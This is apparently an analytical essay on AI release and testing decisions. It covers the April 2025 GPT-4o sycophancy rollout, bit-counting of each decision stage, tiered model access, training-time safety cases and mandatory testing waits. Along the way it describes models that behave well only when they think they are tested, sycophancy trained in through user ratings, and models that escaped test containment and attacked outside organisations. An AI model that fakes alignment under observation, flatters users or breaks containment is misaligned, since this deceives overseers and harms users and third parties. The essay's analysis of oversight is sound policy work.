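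The conversations also reflect how people used the previous model. A more capable model may attract new uses, and the faults that appear in those uses won't show up in old conversations. The comparison with real use left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Outsiders usually have no access to recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less only 64% of the time.

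A realistic test may fail for a different reason if a misaligned model assumes it is always being tested. Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, consider a model that behaves badly only when it is sure it is in real use. This model would pass a replay of an ordinary conversation even if it didn't recognise the test, because such a conversation doesn't prove that the model has been released. Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real use look more like a test, so that the model can never be sure. Developers could then rely on the good behaviour they saw in testing for as long as the model remained unsure, even though its values would be no better.

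## What a release decision can and cannot convey

Even a test that no model can recognise as a test helps only if the people deciding on a release act on its results. In April 2025, OpenAI's own testers noticed something wrong with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

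*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose among many versions of a ChatGPT update, which its engineers had made from slightly different recipes. The company first kept a handful of versions with the highest scores on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave them to some of its users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day.

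The last check was a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought the update, HH, felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI chose to launch HH, which had good test results, even though some experts disliked it.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

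Accounts differ on how clear the warning had been. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, some employees had identified the problem, but OpenAI based its decision on testers' vaguer concerns.

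### What each stage contributed

Neither account gives the exact number of candidates. If there were 40 versions and five finalists, each stage could have conveyed at most the following about which version to release.

| Stage | Basis for the choice | Most bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40 versions to five finalists | Test scores | 3 |
| Five finalists to HH | Users' reactions | 2.3 |
| Launch or withhold HH | OpenAI's judgement | 1 |

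Test scores and users' reactions account for 5.3 of the 6.3 bits. People had written the tests, but none that could affect a launch measured sycophancy, so the first stage did nothing to remove versions that flattered users.

The testers' considered judgement could influence only the last bit, which the A/B results also influenced. OpenAI launched HH even though the testers disliked it, and would presumably have launched it if they had liked it, so their opinion made no difference to this release. If OpenAI would always have followed the users' data, the testers' opinion conveyed zero bits.

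The testers would have had more influence if they had judged all five finalists before users picked one. When testers judge only the version users picked, they can only accept or reject it, and rejecting it also means giving up its improvements in science and coding. Choosing among all five would have let them convey up to 2.3 bits, and they might have found a version with most of the improvements and less of the flattery. That would have worked only if the finalists differed in how much they flattered, and they may not have if they all learned from the same reward signals.

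### Why users and testers disagreed

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

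The A/B tests then measured much the same thing. OpenAI's usual metrics in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well.

Users and testers were also judging different things. A user who gets an encouraging reply about a business plan sees only that reply, which may be deserved, while a tester who reads dozens of conversations can see that the model encourages every plan. Many of the people who complained after the launch were in a position more like the testers', because they could compare absurd examples online.

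Daily use is an even more ambiguous sign. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This makes daily use a poor measure of whether a model is good for people, though it doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

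An example with invented numbers shows how OpenAI could have combined the testers' objections with the A/B results. Suppose one update in ten is too sycophantic, and testers object to 80% of those and 20% of the others. An update they object to then has a 31% chance of being too sycophantic. Suppose also that 90% of sycophantic updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60% of the others, because people like flattery. A good A/B result then raises the chance to 40%. On these numbers, users' enthusiasm was weak evidence that the testers were right, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to discount their concern.

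If the update has a 40% chance of being bad, OpenAI should withhold it when launching a bad update would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as withholding a good one. The company would probably have accepted that ratio after the rollback. Before a launch, though, delay is certain to hurt the company, while much of the harm from a bad model would fall on its users.

### The version that OpenAI went back to

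The rollback was also a release decision, and it had a similar flaw. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written were too sycophantic. An older version would have flattered users less, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG was therefore a poor reference point. Comparing HH with it would have revealed only the latest increase in sycophancy, not the earlier drift. HH was in general use for only a few days before GG became the default again. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how much any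 one version was to blame.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was proxy scores or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. Under these rules, the launch decision can depend on what the testers think. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, consider letting volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations even with small updates.

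Some later events are consistent with the promise. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also consistent with it, since deception was one of the four problems on the list. But developers can measure deception to some extent, so the decision doesn't show that testers' impressions alone could stop the release of a model that users liked.

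The opposing pressure is strong. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done better.

OpenAI has also put release deadlines ahead of security warnings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Some of OpenAI's models later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The employees' concern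 was different from Model Behavior's, but in both cases the company's own experts warned it before the harm occurred.

David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wrote that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, promising to listen to testers will do little on its own, since OpenAI already had testers in April 2025 and had asked for their opinion.

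### One model with two kinds of access

A release decision can have more than two outcomes. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the difference. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos 5.2 lacks those safeguards (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*), and organisations must apply through a verification programme to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

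Anthropic had split a model this way in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, handled certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as some attempts to extract answers for training other models. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests.

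A release decision can carry more bits than a simple launch if it sets which users can access which subjects. With four risky subjects and three groups of users, ranked by how much the developer trusts them, the developer could open each subject to nobody, the most trusted group, the top two groups or everyone. Four options for each of four subjects make 256 combinations, or 8 bits.

Those bits reflect Anthropic's decision about who may use which abilities. They don't affect the model's values, which training had already settled. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so if the model tends to flatter people or hide its mistakes, it will do so under both names unless a safeguard intervenes. Even then, we can't infer from the intervention what the model would have preferred to do.

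Restricting access can still limit the damage from bad values, and it gives the developer time to observe a model before more people use it. But the first users may not encounter the faults that matter most to later ones. Security specialists using a model to look for software bugs are unlikely to discover that it encourages delusions. A company that widens access because the first group had no complaints may repeat OpenAI's mistake with a different set of users.

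The developer doesn't always make the release decision. The US government has restricted earlier versions of Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the gap between what companies use internally and what they release. A model may therefore be off the market because a government is concerned about cyberattacks, so outsiders can't infer from its absence what the developer thought of its values.

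### Safety cases during training

Keeping a model from the public doesn't undo what it has already done inside the company. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on February 24, 2026, and four months later had still not released it publicly. If such a model helps train its successor, it can pass on a fault even if the public never uses it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that internal use can create risks of misuse and misalignment, and that thieves could steal the weights of a model nobody is using. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones earlier.

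In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines that would move part of the release decision into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying AI models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge with each generation of models.

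*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, gives the details. The safety case has to cover how training avoids creating misaligned behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the run. Someone who did not write the safety case then looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

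Giving each reviewer a veto makes it much easier to stop a run. If three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a serious fault, and they judge independently, at least one will notice it 88% of the time, while a majority will notice it only 50% of the time. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs, the three together will stop 27% of them. Reviewers who read the same documents and work to the same deadline will tend to miss the same faults, so the benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

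Ten yes-or-no reviews can convey up to 10 bits if developers can correct the problem after a veto and continue the run. If a veto ends the run for good, the reviews convey at most about 3.5 bits, because the run either stops at one of the ten or finishes, which allows only 11 outcomes. The dissent report can contribute far more, because its criticisms arrive while the training team can still act on them.

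Another guideline covers models that train other models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including the data it generated and the answers it graded, so that they can remove its influence. This would let developers use a judgement about one model to correct its successors. It is the hardest part to carry out, since a successor may have finished training before anyone discovers the fault.

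At about the same time, OpenAI paused training of its latest model because agents had gained access to sensitive systems and behaved unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company was resuming training by late October with stronger containment. It had moved its models into offline environments and used its strongest models to look for ways out. Those models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The stronger containment limits what a model can reach, much as Anthropic's access rules limit who can reach the model, but it doesn't change the model's values.

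Earlier review is also difficult because the model isn't finished and, as OpenAI points out, may not have completed its alignment training. Later training may remove faults found at that stage or undo good results. Reviewers can judge the reward signals and the monitoring more confidently than they can judge what the finished model will value.

Reviewers also have to feel free to object. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their dismissal as safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 has left former colleagues afraid to speak openly and unsure where the limits are. One of the three co-led OpenAI's safety-case programme. They deny having been the source of a press leak, and theirs is only one side of the dispute. But reviewers who fear losing their jobs will report less dissent. OpenAI also wants to use performance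 reviews to hold senior managers responsible for incidents, which could make the managers more careful or less keen to find incidents.

### Minimum testing periods

Another proposal, from annawang (2026) in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, is to require a fixed period of testing that no manager can shorten. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, the developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could allow earlier use of one named checkpoint for a specific purpose, such as stopping another model that is already causing harm.

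The hash prevents a developer from testing one checkpoint and then using another. It could also help when developers discard failed checkpoints and try again. If the auditor records the result for every checkpoint on file, people deciding on a release can find out how many others failed before this one passed.

Under this proposal, the developer may keep training a checkpoint while waiting. annawang considered blocking this training too, but thought developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep improving their methods during the wait, which could lead to a sudden jump in ability once training resumed.

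Outside testers currently get little time with a model before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list its author compiled with an AI model and spot-checked, gives several examples. METR had an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days and spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. A minimum of 10 or 14 calendar days would fall well short of that.

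How much a longer test helps depends on how often a fault appears. If testers come across a fault once every 30 days on average, they have about a 10% chance of finding it in three days, 37% in 14 days and 86% in 60 days. If they would come across it only once in ten years on average, the chance is about 2% even with 90 days of testing. More time does little if the model recognises the tests or, as with HH, if nobody acts on what the testers find.

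Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports a similar rule. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Under the part quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a much more capable model could not help to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

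Waiting periods appear to delay AI progress only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement only weakly confirms them.

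People who want to slow AI down regard such short delays as a weakness. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on improving their models as equal to a wait or slightly better, and would ideally have both. But a wait, unlike a cap, guarantees time to examine a particular model's values before that model can influence the next one.

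Another disagreement is whether the public should get a model before the company's own researchers do. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would let a model help build its successor only after the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their research. HH is a good example of what they hope for, since ordinary users took two days or less to expose a fault that OpenAI's whole process had let through.

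The same episode shows the risk, because those users were exposed to the fault. For a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, a rollback after three days might come too late. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce the danger in the short term. It still tends to favour early release, because delaying only the public version leaves the most capable models in the hands of a few people and gives everyone else less time to prepare.

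Any of these rules is easier to follow if competitors have to follow it too. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also risks speeding the field up. A company that waits 60 days on its own gives its rivals time to catch up, and the pressure to shorten the next wait will come from the same people who set it. A legal minimum would remove much of that pressure during the wait, but the company would still face it when deciding whether to release.

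A fixed wait is the same for every model, so by itself it conveys nothing about values. Someone still has to decide what to do with the results. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block releases and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgement calls. Lifland supports giving governments this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A government reviewer has less to gain from a launch than the company does, but may face the same choice OpenAI did, when scores were good and users were satisfied but a few experts thought something was off.
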